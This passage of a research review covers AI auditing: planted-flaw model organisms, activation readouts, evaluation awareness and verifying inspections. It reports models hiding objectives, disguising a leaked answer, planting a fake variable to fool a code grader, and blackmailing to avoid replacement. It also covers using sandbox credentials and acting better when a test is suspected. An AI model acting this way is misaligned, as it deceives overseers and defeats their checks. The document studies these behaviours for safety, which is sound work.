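Other tools distracted the investigator agent from work that would have succeeded. Agents that read the Petri results asked the target about a third as many questions as agents without them, and half of the agents with the results spent their questions on ideas from those results. Honesty steering was worse because the steered models often made false confessions of misbehaviour, which the agent then pursued. A confession under steering is therefore weak evidence unless a harmless model doesn't confess under the same steering.

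It can also be hard to get from a clue to the right hypothesis. For the model that faked its programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. That was a good clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never checked whether the model was writing the expected answers into its programs. Agents can misinterpret evidence from behaviour too. The Petri results described one model's growing enthusiasm quite directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

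These are shortfalls in practice, and some of them are due to the investigator. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help. But a developer that plans to run audits with an AI agent needs to test the agent and the tool together.

### A better result for internal access

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published a more favourable result for natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. They reused the hidden objective from the 2025 game in a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. The variant's training documents included an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the variant to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why.

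The investigator, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Noticing a habit, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, did not count as success. According to Anthropic, the investigator succeeded 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and no access to the training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

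The results differ from AuditBench's partly because the investigator had a different task. An AuditBench investigator succeeds by naming a behaviour, which enough prompting can often bring out. Here the investigator had to find the reason behind many behaviours, and the model had learned to hide that reason. The autoencoder helped the investigator find the reason, but didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits it found.

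The two studies also used different tools and investigators. AuditBench didn't test natural language autoencoders, and Haiku 4.5 is less capable than Sonnet 4.6. The later study reports comparisons with conversation, sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data, but not with the helper-driven prompting that did best in AuditBench. So we don't know whether cheaper black-box methods would have found the hidden reason too.

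When the investigator could search all the training data, the autoencoder again raised the investigator's success rate. When it could search only the documents from the first stage of training, the investigator usually found the invented study almost at once, and the autoencoder didn't help. A developer auditing its own model has the training data, so this comparison should matter most to it, unless the flaw has no obvious source in the data.

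It is also uncertain whether the descriptions came from the activations. They sometimes named the invented study, but the autoencoder is a copy of the model under investigation, so it could have recalled the study instead. Autoencoders trained on a later layer, presumably from the same starting copy, produced descriptions that didn't mention reward models at all, which counts against recall. But it also suggests that the method depends on the choice of layer. The researchers knew from earlier work which layer to read, but an auditor facing an unfamiliar flaw might choose the wrong one.

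This test used one model with one hidden objective, and the investigator still failed at least 85% of the time. It is evidence that internal access can sometimes reveal a motive that conversation misses, but it doesn't show how often that would happen with other models.

### How realistic a planted flaw is

All these results come from model organisms, and how researchers plant a flaw affects how easily a tool can find it. Training a model on a narrow set of examples can leave traces in its activations that a gradually developed flaw would not, and it can also damage the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), the results of interpretability methods depended strongly and unpredictably on how the organisms had been trained.

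In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace looked for a pattern in these differences. They argue that a good model organism has the planted behaviour but keeps the original model's abilities and writing style, and has no obvious sign of the flaw in its activations. Most earlier studies had checked little beyond the planted behaviour.

Wang and colleagues took 80 published organisms, each with a hidden rule for a decision such as whether to buy a car, whose makers had trained them to imitate example answers. The organisms kept about 86% of the original model's score for chat quality, but only 47% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. Wang and colleagues then trained organisms with the same 80 rules using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which did much less damage. The logit lens improved most on the organisms whose knowledge and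 chat quality improved most. Damage to an organism can therefore make a tool look worse than it is, and traces of narrow training can make a tool look better than it is.

The same team planted biases about a patient's race, age or sex in a medical question-answering model, for instance a tendency to recommend low doses for Asian patients. An agent then audited 163 versions of the model, with and without three internal tools. All three tools helped it identify the racial bias, but steering made it worse at identifying the age bias. Versions with the racial bias revealed more about it if they kept more of their medical accuracy. Versions with the sex bias revealed less about it if they kept more of their chat quality.

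These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that the damage caused the differences. Because the correlations run in opposite directions, no standard correction can fix a success rate from an unrealistic organism. It is better to test a tool on flaws planted in several different ways.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers can also work without a planted flaw and ask why an ordinary model did something odd. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) did this by changing the prompt and measuring the effect.

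In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` gives whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. The argument names caused the mistake. When an investigating agent renamed them `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

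The researchers repeated this procedure on thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. True claims came from edits that had changed it by at least 50 points, and false ones from edits that had changed it by no more than 15. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the probability that each claim was true, first from the original conversation alone and then with up to five uses of an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

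None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, they changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and every confidence interval included zero. The result was the same for a second target model and with predictors from two other companies. It also stayed the same after an AI agent spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool.

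The tools' output usually included references to both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. A judge found an explicit statement of the cause in the natural language autoencoder's descriptions for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit had an effect.

Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same tools do better on planted flaws. If a model has learned to hide a secret word, the word can appear in its activations without appearing in the conversation, so an investigator only has to look for what doesn't belong. The name `max`, by contrast, was already in the prompt, so finding it in the activations doesn't establish that it caused the mistake.

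They also questioned how much internal tools help to generate hypotheses. They took four explanations that natural language autoencoders had helped to find, including the faulty training data that made Claude answer English prompts in Russian. Given only a description of each behaviour, two older Claude models named the right cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts for every behaviour. A developer might have reached the same hypotheses without reading the activations, though it would still have had to work out which one was right.

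The design does favour behavioural methods in one respect, because it includes only behaviours whose causes show up when somebody edits the prompt. A developer could always have run the edit instead of reading the activations. The design also excludes steering and other interventions on the activations, because they would come close to running the experiment itself. And a mistake about a function is very different from a concealed motive. The result is still a bad sign for harder cases, since we don't yet have reason to trust a tool where nobody can check it if it can't explain an ordinary mistake.

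### What follows for flaws nobody planted

The answer is known in an auditing game because somebody planted the flaw, and in Karvonen and colleagues' study because a change to the prompt revealed the cause. Neither design can include flaws that nobody planted and no prompt reveals, which are the ones that would best justify internal access. So we can't assume that a tool that finds 47% of the planted flaws in one group of models will find 47% of real ones.

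These studies also don't show that tests of behaviour are enough. The AuditBench models had learned not to confess, but they had not learned to behave well whenever they recognised an audit. Santos-Grueiro's argument about behavioural tests would apply to a model that had, and the only evidence might be in its activations. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperform.

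The success rates in AuditBench also don't account for false alarms. Every model had a planted flaw, and the investigator got ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models. A researcher working with an automated tester of behaviour correctly distinguished three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work from two harmless ones. The automated tester alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide. Five models are too few to estimate a false alarm rate, but a larger test of this kind could provide an estimate.

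Somebody who proposes to rely on internal access should supply these comparisons:

- The same investigator with and without the tool, with the same time and computing budget. The version without it should have the best black-box methods available, including a helper model that writes prompts, and the training data if the developer has it.
- The tool's output on harmless models that have had similar amounts of training, with the rate of false accusations.
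- Results for each way of planting the flaw, as well as the average, and for some flaws that the tool's makers never saw while developing it.
- Measurements of how far the planting changed the model's other abilities, its writing and its activations.
- A test on behaviour that arose without anyone planting it, even if the behaviour is harmless.
- The number of different flaws, since 16 runs on one model don't count as 16 flaws.

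The obvious alternative to the detector of deception in coding tasks is a language model that reads the transcript and the test logs. Suppose the language model catches 90 of 100 staged deceptions and the detector catches 85. The detector could still be worth having if it catches 8 of the 10 that the language model misses, but it would be worth very little if it catches none of them. The proposal should report how many of the language model's misses the detector catches, along with the extra false alarms from using both.

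## Judging internal evidence in developers' pre-release audits

Unlike the organiser of an auditing game, a developer auditing a new model before release doesn't know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. Developers publish the results in a system card, a report released with the model. Anthropic's cards now include evidence from activations. When judging that evidence, it helps to separate what the model did from what a readout method produced, and then to look for confirmation that doesn't come from another readout.

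### A suspicion that the training data confirmed

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. The transcripts didn't show why, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the model's activations with a natural language autoencoder. In one case, the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian, even in the text before the word "vodka", the obvious hint in the prompt. When the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

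The team then counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language in five transcripts where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions mentioned the language the model would switch to well before the switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. So the autoencoder wasn't mentioning foreign languages at random.

A fixation on such weak cues suggested a mistake in the training data. If somebody had translated foreign prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, a model trained on those pairs would learn to guess a user's "real" language from slight traces in the English. The team later found training examples of this kind.

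This is good confirmation because the examples were in the training data whether or not the autoencoder's descriptions were right. It supports the hypothesis about the data but doesn't show that every sentence in the descriptions is correct. Retraining the model without the faulty pairs would test more directly whether they caused the switching. A developer might also have thought of the hypothesis without reading any activations, as older Claude models did in the study by Karvonen and colleagues.

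Another finding from the same audit has weaker support. Testers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and rigged its calculating tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, which looks like a lie about the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

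The developers checked this with a method that estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. They found that a feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the problem, and that it contributed more to the output than the feature for the tool's result. That is fair evidence about where the number came from. It is still uncertain whether the model meant to mislead the user, because the only evidence of intent is where the word "deception" appeared in descriptions that often contain confabulations.

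### When a readout matches what the transcript already shows

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview describes several incidents in which earlier versions of the model hid what they had done. In one, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked number without saying where it came from. It also widened its margin of error, writing that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

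Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to examine the model's activations during this episode. Features associated with cheating and avoiding suspicion became active once the answer appeared. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that the breach was an accident.

The activations add little to the case for concealment here, since the model wrote its reasoning down. They give some support to the claim that the search was an accident, but that claim relies on not finding a feature for bad intentions, so its strength depends on how well the autoencoder covers them.

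Anthropic also concludes more broadly that such features show the earlier versions "were aware their actions were deceptive", even where the text left this unclear. It is more careful elsewhere in the card, where it says that features for fake smiles and hidden struggle, which became active when the model discussed its own circumstances, may reflect only the literal content of the text. The same could be true of the incidents. A feature for concealment might become active because the code deletes a file, regardless of who wrote the code or why. One could test this by running the model on similar code with an innocent purpose and checking whether the feature is just as active.

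Another example comes from training, where a program or another model, called a grader, scores each answer. The model had to finish a task without using macros. It used them anyway and added an unused variable called `No_macro_used`, set to `True`. Descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". This motive appears nowhere in the model's writing, so the readout adds information. But Anthropic notes that it didn't test whether thinking about a grader affected what the model wrote. It could have tested this by editing the description, as in the experiment that changed the rhyme about a rabbit.

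### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

Training data can confirm a hypothesis about a language switch, but there is no comparable check for evaluation awareness, in which a model represents, either in its written output or only internally, that it is being tested. As Santos-Grueiro argued, a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test will pass the test.

The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is how often the model mentions a test in its answers or written reasoning, but this can be misleading. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned being evaluated without being asked in only 2.3%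 of cases, down from 11.0%. Anyone who counted only these unprompted mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic therefore looked for awareness in the activations too. An automated investigator ran the model through many test scenarios, and Anthropic removed transcripts whose scenario openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. It then used a natural language autoencoder's verbalizer to describe the activation at the token just before each of the model's turns. Another model judged whether the description showed signs of awareness, such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation". Anthropic calls the awareness unverbalized if the description shows it but the model's own text doesn't.

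In its summary, Anthropic says that Mythos Preview "privately considers the possibility that it's being tested" in about 29% of transcripts. That number doesn't appear directly in the detailed results, where 71.3% of conversations showed no unverbalized awareness, leaving 28.7%. So the 29% seems to be a share of separate conversations, and the result looks very different with other units.

| Unit | Test scenarios | Ordinary coding sessions |
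| --- | --- | --- |
| One turn by the model | 7.6%, verbalized or not | 0.3% |
| One conversation | About 29%, unverbalized only | At most 1.5% |
| One full investigation, which may contain several conversations | More than half | |

The coding sessions, taken from use inside Anthropic, were a control. Seven of about 2,700 turns in 465 sessions showed awareness, so at most seven sessions (1.5%) contained any. In the test scenarios, a further 9.4% of turns were too ambiguous to classify.

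Longer conversations have more chances to be flagged. If each turn independently had a 7.6% chance, about 55% of ten-turn conversations would contain at least one flagged turn. Anyone comparing two models on this measure should check that the conversations were about equally long. Anthropic had not applied the method to earlier models, so the 29% had no baseline.

Anthropic considered the rate low enough, together with its other evidence, to give it "a reasonably comprehensive understanding" of how the model behaves in unusual situations. This is less convincing because the awareness was especially common in the scenarios where developers most need trustworthy results: being shut down, acting with a lot of autonomy when the stakes are high, and discovering unethical or dangerous information. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's scores on these scenarios, but a model that behaved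 well because it suspected a test would also get good scores.

The descriptions may be wrong. In one scenario, the model plays a shopping assistant for an illegal market, and a user tries to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refuses and writes about nuclear proliferation. The verbalizer describes a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". But almost anyone reading the conversation would guess that it was a test, and the verbalizer may have inferred the same thing by text inversion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this is less likely than when the model is asked a follow-up question, because the verbalizer receives only one activation and not the whole conversation.

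Anthropic also trained a probe to distinguish prompts that include "this is a test" from prompts that describe the same situation without that statement. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Two methods meant to measure the same thing should agree more than that, so at least one must measure it poorly.

### Suppressing the suspicion

If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, then removing the suspicion should make it behave worse. Anthropic tried this on an early version of Mythos Preview:

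1. Write pairs of prompts that are alike except for one idea. In some pairs, an agent either recognises that it is being tested or doesn't. Other pairs concern whether anyone is monitoring the output, or whether an agent behaves differently when observed.
2. Subtract the activations for one prompt in each pair from those for the other to get a direction for each idea.
3. Run the behavioural tests again while pushing the activations away from one of these directions. The push was about a tenth as long as a typical activation in the middle layer, because stronger pushes began to produce garbled or strange outputs.
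4. Repeat the tests with directions that should be irrelevant, such as the difference between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

The model mentioned tests less often and behaved somewhat worse. The largest change was that it cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception increased only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with the suppression, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

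The small effect is some evidence against the worst possibility, a model that is honest in tests and would deceive people freely otherwise. But it could also mean that much of the model's suspicion of being tested remained. Anthropic couldn't intervene more strongly without damaging the outputs, and it tested an early version of the model, not the one it released.

### Checking the readings without an answer key

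Nobody can directly verify whether a model suspected it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their readings of suspicion in Opus 4.6 rose and fell when they should. They described the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation.

Readings should be higher on evaluations than in real use, and the results fit that pattern. The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. But the comparison is uncertain. Two flags in 50 sessions are compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. The method also flags a transcript if any of 50 descriptions mentions an evaluation, so if one description in 1,000 did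 so wrongly, the method would flag about 5% of transcripts from those errors alone.

Readings should fall when a test becomes more realistic. The team had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The readings fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

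The team also pushed the activations towards or away from evaluation awareness, and the readings shifted in the same direction on all six evaluations they tried. This is the least informative of the three checks, because the verbalizer reads those activations. Adding a "test" direction to them could make it write about tests even if the model's view of its situation hadn't changed.

One evaluation allowed a rough check of the verbalizer against the model's own writing. In this scenario, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, and Opus 4.6 fairly often wrote that it suspected a test. The verbalizer detected this suspicion less often than the model wrote about it, and its descriptions didn't mention a test even at the tokens next to the written remarks.

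Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the readings are useful for comparing evaluations or conditions. They warn that a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model believes 20% of the time that it is in a test. The 29% for Mythos Preview came from the same kind of readout, so the same warning applies.

### A model organism with a known answer

In November 2026, Donnelly and colleagues published a model organism to supply the missing ground truth. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that write the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep writing the symbol in its answers but to mention neither evaluations nor the symbol in its written reasoning. The presence or absence of the symbol then serves as a label for whether the model believes a prompt is an evaluation.

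The label depends heavily on what the model is told. On one set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5.0% of answers normally and in 94.3% when the model was told in its instructions that this was an evaluation. When it was told that this wasn't an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset tested.

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They tested ten linear probes, an activation oracle with 18 ways of reading its answers, and 22 versions of the Jacobian lens. This lens, which Anthropic used in its work on a "global workspace", estimates which words an activation makes more likely later. The table shows the AUROC of the best version of each method, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

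| Data | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real users' conversations | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| Reasoning questions | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench, a test of evaluation awareness | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers, another such test | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

None of the methods is reliable, and these figures overstate their performance because each column shows the best of many attempts. The reasoning questions were also easier than they should have been, because their prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Four of the probes used contrasting prompts about evaluation and deployment, including one taken from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7. Their medians were between 0.45 and 0.56.

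The researchers also used one of those four directions, which had failed as a probe, to push the model's activations towards "deployment". On the real users' conversations, the share of answers with the symbol fell from 14.8% to 0.9%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, it fell only from 99.7% to 90.6%. So a direction that is bad at detecting awareness may still change it, but suppression can leave most of the awareness in place when a prompt looks a lot like a test. If the same is true of Claude, Anthropic's suppression experiments may understate how much awareness affects behaviour on its most artificial tests.

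These results may not apply directly to the Claude cards. Donnelly and colleagues didn't test a natural language autoencoder, the method that produced the 29% figure. They also fitted every method to the original Qwen model, and the later training may have changed how the model organism represents evaluations. Most importantly, the symbol mainly tracks the format of exam questions. It was almost absent when the model acted as an agent with tools, even if the instructions called the task an evaluation. Anthropic is more concerned about a model noticing that a scenario is suspicious than about one recognising an exam, and there is still no ground truth for the first kind of awareness.

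### The Opus 4.8 card and its critics

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, rates the overall alignment risk as "very low", though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. One published critique calls the card unusually thorough but argues that some of Anthropic's conclusions are more confident than its methods justify. The critique doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

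One objection is that a model may not write down all of its reasoning. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 wrote about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Using a verbalizer, Anthropic found signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of the episodes it sampled, and signs of exploiting the grader in about 0.5%. Thinking about a grader can be harmless, so the fairer comparison is between 0.1% and 0.5%, though it is a loose one because Anthropic counts some benign cases in the 0.5%. If the verbalizer is right, people who read only the written reasoning miss most of this behaviour, but Anthropic can't rely on the verbalizer to fill that gap if it is wrong. Anthropic accepts in the card that written reasoning alone may not be enough to monitor for this.

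The critique also questions the suppression experiments. When its evaluation awareness was suppressed, Opus 4.8 showed moderate increases in cooperating with misuse, deceiving users and leaving out important information. Anthropic suggests that awareness may make the model slightly more honest and thorough. But one of the irrelevant directions reduced the model's mentions of tests about as much as the directions meant to suppress awareness, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the model at all. The critique concludes that the behavioural scores become less informative under either explanation.

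That is right if Anthropic's interpretation is correct, because a model that is more honest when it suspects a test will be less honest in use than it was in testing. If the effect was a general disturbance, the conclusion doesn't follow. The scores would be as informative as before the experiment, and Anthropic would lose only the extra reassurance the experiment was supposed to provide.

The last objection is that the evaluators were too closely related to the model. Opus 4.7 summarised the training transcripts of its successor and scored some of its tests, and a variant of Opus 4.7 was one of the two automated investigators. Anthropic checked for favouritism by telling the judge that the work came from Claude, but this can't reveal a blind spot that both models share. The card does include some outside evidence from the UK AI Security Institute, which found that Opus 4.8, when asked, could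 tell evaluations from real use with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7.

In the card, Anthropic mainly answers that the internal signs of awareness didn't lead to more misaligned behaviour. This helps only if the tests would have caught such behaviour, and evaluation awareness puts that in doubt. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

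### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's cards have included suppression experiments since at least the Claude Opus 4.5 card of November 2025. The Opus 4.6 card added an estimate of unverbalized awareness. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on that card in *Claude Opus 4.6*, predicted that later models would get better at recognising tests but mention them less. He agreed with Anthropic that this wasn't distorting the results much yet.

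Anthropic rated the risk "very low" through the early summer, including in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5. It raised the rating to "low" with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. It doesn't cite any reading of the models' activations as a reason. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" in its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

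The newest card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that both expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated, and did so more often than any other recent Claude model. So the second half of Mowshowitz's prediction hasn't held for this model. Anthropic says the suspicion makes it harder to predict how the models will behave in real use. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment is still "low" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

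This affects how to read one of the card's better results. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 could have done better partly because it recognised the test. However, Opus 5.5 had a rate of 3.3% and expressed suspicion less often, so recognition probably isn't the whole explanation. Measuring unverbalized awareness on these same tasks would help, but no one has a trustworthy method for doing so.

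### Findings that developers select themselves

Anthropic's internal evidence is hard to compare with that of other developers. Donnelly and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card as reporting how often a model verbalizes evaluation awareness. That measure comes from reading the model's text, so it can't be compared with the 29% for Mythos Preview. The Gemini probes that Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind described are designed to detect misuse by users, not whether Gemini suspects a test. A developer that looks for unverbalized awareness and reports it may seem to have a worse model than a developer that doesn't look for it.

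Anthropic chooses which layer and tokens to read, what counts as awareness, and which transcripts to print. The Mythos Preview card illustrates unverbalized awareness with four conversations that both the verbalizer and the probe flagged. Anthropic says so, but cases where the two methods agree make them look better than their weak correlation across all the transcripts does. The card also includes unflattering results, such as the noisy probe and the incidents of concealment. Including them suggests candour, though readers still can't tell what Anthropic left out.

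Readers can't tell from the Russian replies alone how much to trust the autoencoder's next suggestion. They would also need to know how many other suggestions the team followed up during the same audit and how many of those turned out to be wrong. One confirmed cause out of three suggestions would be impressive, but one out of 50 would mean that the autoencoder mostly produces guesses.

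## Showing outsiders that an internal inspection is sound

An outside reader of a system card needs to know whether the developer inspected the same weights its customers use, whether it ran the inspection as it says, and whether it interpreted the results correctly. Cryptography and secure hardware can be used to verify much of the first two without anyone having to trust the developer. They can't be used to verify the interpretation, so a proposal that offers cryptographic proof of an inspection may cover only the easier parts.

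### Tying the inspection to the deployed weights

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a program calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function always gives 256 bits, however large the file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights, so a developer can publish it. A protocol built on it could work like this:

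1. Before the inspection, the developer publishes the fingerprint F of the model's weights. This commits the developer to one file. It doesn't show that the file is the model on sale.
2. An auditor gets the weights in a secure room, calculates their fingerprint and finds that it is F. The auditor then inspects the weights and signs a report that names F. The auditor now knows which file the report describes, but everyone else has to trust the auditor.
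3. After release, a customer sends the developer's server a random number. A security chip in the server signs a message that contains this number and the fingerprint of the weights the machine has loaded, using a key that the chip's manufacturer built in. This is called remote attestation. The random number shows that the message is new and not a recording.
4. The customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprint with the one in the auditor's report.

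If everything matches, the machine that signed the message had loaded the file that the auditor inspected. This assumes that the manufacturer's key is still secret and that the chip measures correctly. Researchers with physical access to a machine have extracted such keys from some chips, and here the developer or its cloud provider has that access. The customer also needs to know that the same machine produced the answers, so the machine should sign those too.

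Some mismatches would have harmless causes. Developers often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint even if the model behaves almost the same, so the auditor should inspect the rounded version. F covers only the weights. The prompt template and the tools need their own fingerprints, since changing them produces what Mahran counts as a different system.

None of the four steps checks what the auditor's measurements mean. If the auditor relied on a probe that actually measures the length of answers, the protocol guarantees only that customers are using a model whose answers had an acceptable length. The protocol also doesn't help if the inspection missed something, such as the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described.

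### Proving a computation without revealing the weights

The second step requires the developer to show somebody the weights. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this by letting the developer prove that it ran a computation correctly while keeping some of the numbers secret. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which applies such proofs to claims about training, uses the standard terms of a public statement, x, and a secret witness, w, that makes the statement true. For a probe, the statement could be "the weights with fingerprint F, run on this transcript, give this probe a score of 1.2", and the witness would be the weights.

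A useful proof system has four properties. An honest developer can always produce a proof that the auditor accepts (completeness), and a dishonest one has almost no chance of producing an acceptable proof of a false statement (soundness). The proof reveals nothing about the weights except that the statement is true (zero knowledge). The proof's size and checking time grow more slowly than the computation itself (succinctness), so a journalist with a laptop could check a proof about a model that takes a data centre to run.

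Making the proof takes a lot of computation. The developer has to write the network's calculation as a huge system of equations, then prove that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports how zkLLM, an earlier system, performed on Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights. Proving one run of the model took 388.3 seconds, and checking the 183-kilobyte proof took 2.36 seconds.

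At that speed, proving a million responses one after another would take about 12 years. An audit needs far fewer proofs, and if each of the 300 test cases from the section on error rates took one run, they would take about 32 hours. So for a model the size of Llama-2-7B, the time required rules out proving everything the model does in use, but it doesn't rule out proving the results of a test. The most advanced models are much larger.

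The same paper proposes a method that needs much less computation. The developer commits to all the activations from a run, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the activations along a path through the network. The customer checks the arithmetic along that path in about 12 milliseconds. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, because a customer who holds only a fingerprint of the model must also receive the weights along the path. The method therefore reveals some of what a zero-knowledge proof would hide, and it checks only a sample of the calculation.

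In *NanoZK* (2026), the developer keeps the weights secret and publishes a fingerprint of the activations that pass from each layer to the next. The developer proves each layer separately, so many machines can work on the proofs at once. Each layer's proof takes up only a few kilobytes, but the reported sizes cover layers up to 768 numbers wide, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model from 2019. The verifier also compares a fingerprint of the weights with the model's announced identity, much as the customer does in the protocol above.

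This design could suit readout methods, because it already fixes the activations at every layer. A developer could add a proof that a probe's score came from the activations at layer 20. A linear probe is only a weighted sum, so the extra proof should be small.

Still, a valid proof about one run doesn't show which runs the developer left out. A developer with 50 probes could publish a proof for the one that found nothing. To prevent this, the developer should publish fingerprints of the probe and the threshold in advance, and the auditor should choose the transcripts afterwards. The proof would then show that the developer ran the test as described. Like the proofs about a network's outputs discussed earlier, it wouldn't show what the score means.

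### Why auditors ask for more than proofs

A proof can only confirm the answer to a question that somebody has already asked. Investigators usually have to follow clues, which requires working with the model. In 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors should have white-box access, and should also see documents, code and training data. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which changes to an input would most affect the output, and so find failures faster than by guessing. The auditor can also study the activations, or train the model further to see whether it has dangerous abilities that it normally doesn't show.

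Later evidence supports only part of this case, because the best tools in AuditBench were black-box. But AuditBench measured how well an investigator finds flaws, and outsiders also need to check claims a developer has already made about its model's activations. For example, if Anthropic reports signs of unverbalized awareness in 29% of conversations, nobody can repeat that measurement by chatting with the model.

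Developers have reasons to refuse outsiders access. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, developers also worry that evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to rivals. Proposed safeguards include having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

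Trade secrets are a particular problem for internal evidence. An auditor can describe a model's bad behaviour without revealing how the model is built. To let others judge a readout, the auditor has to explain which layer it came from and what data the readout method was trained on, and a developer might consider both confidential. Casper and colleagues suggested letting auditors query the internals through an interface that doesn't release the weights, or having them work on site under legal agreements. Both arrangements protect the weights better than they protect what the auditor learns from them.

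### What outside evaluators received in 2026

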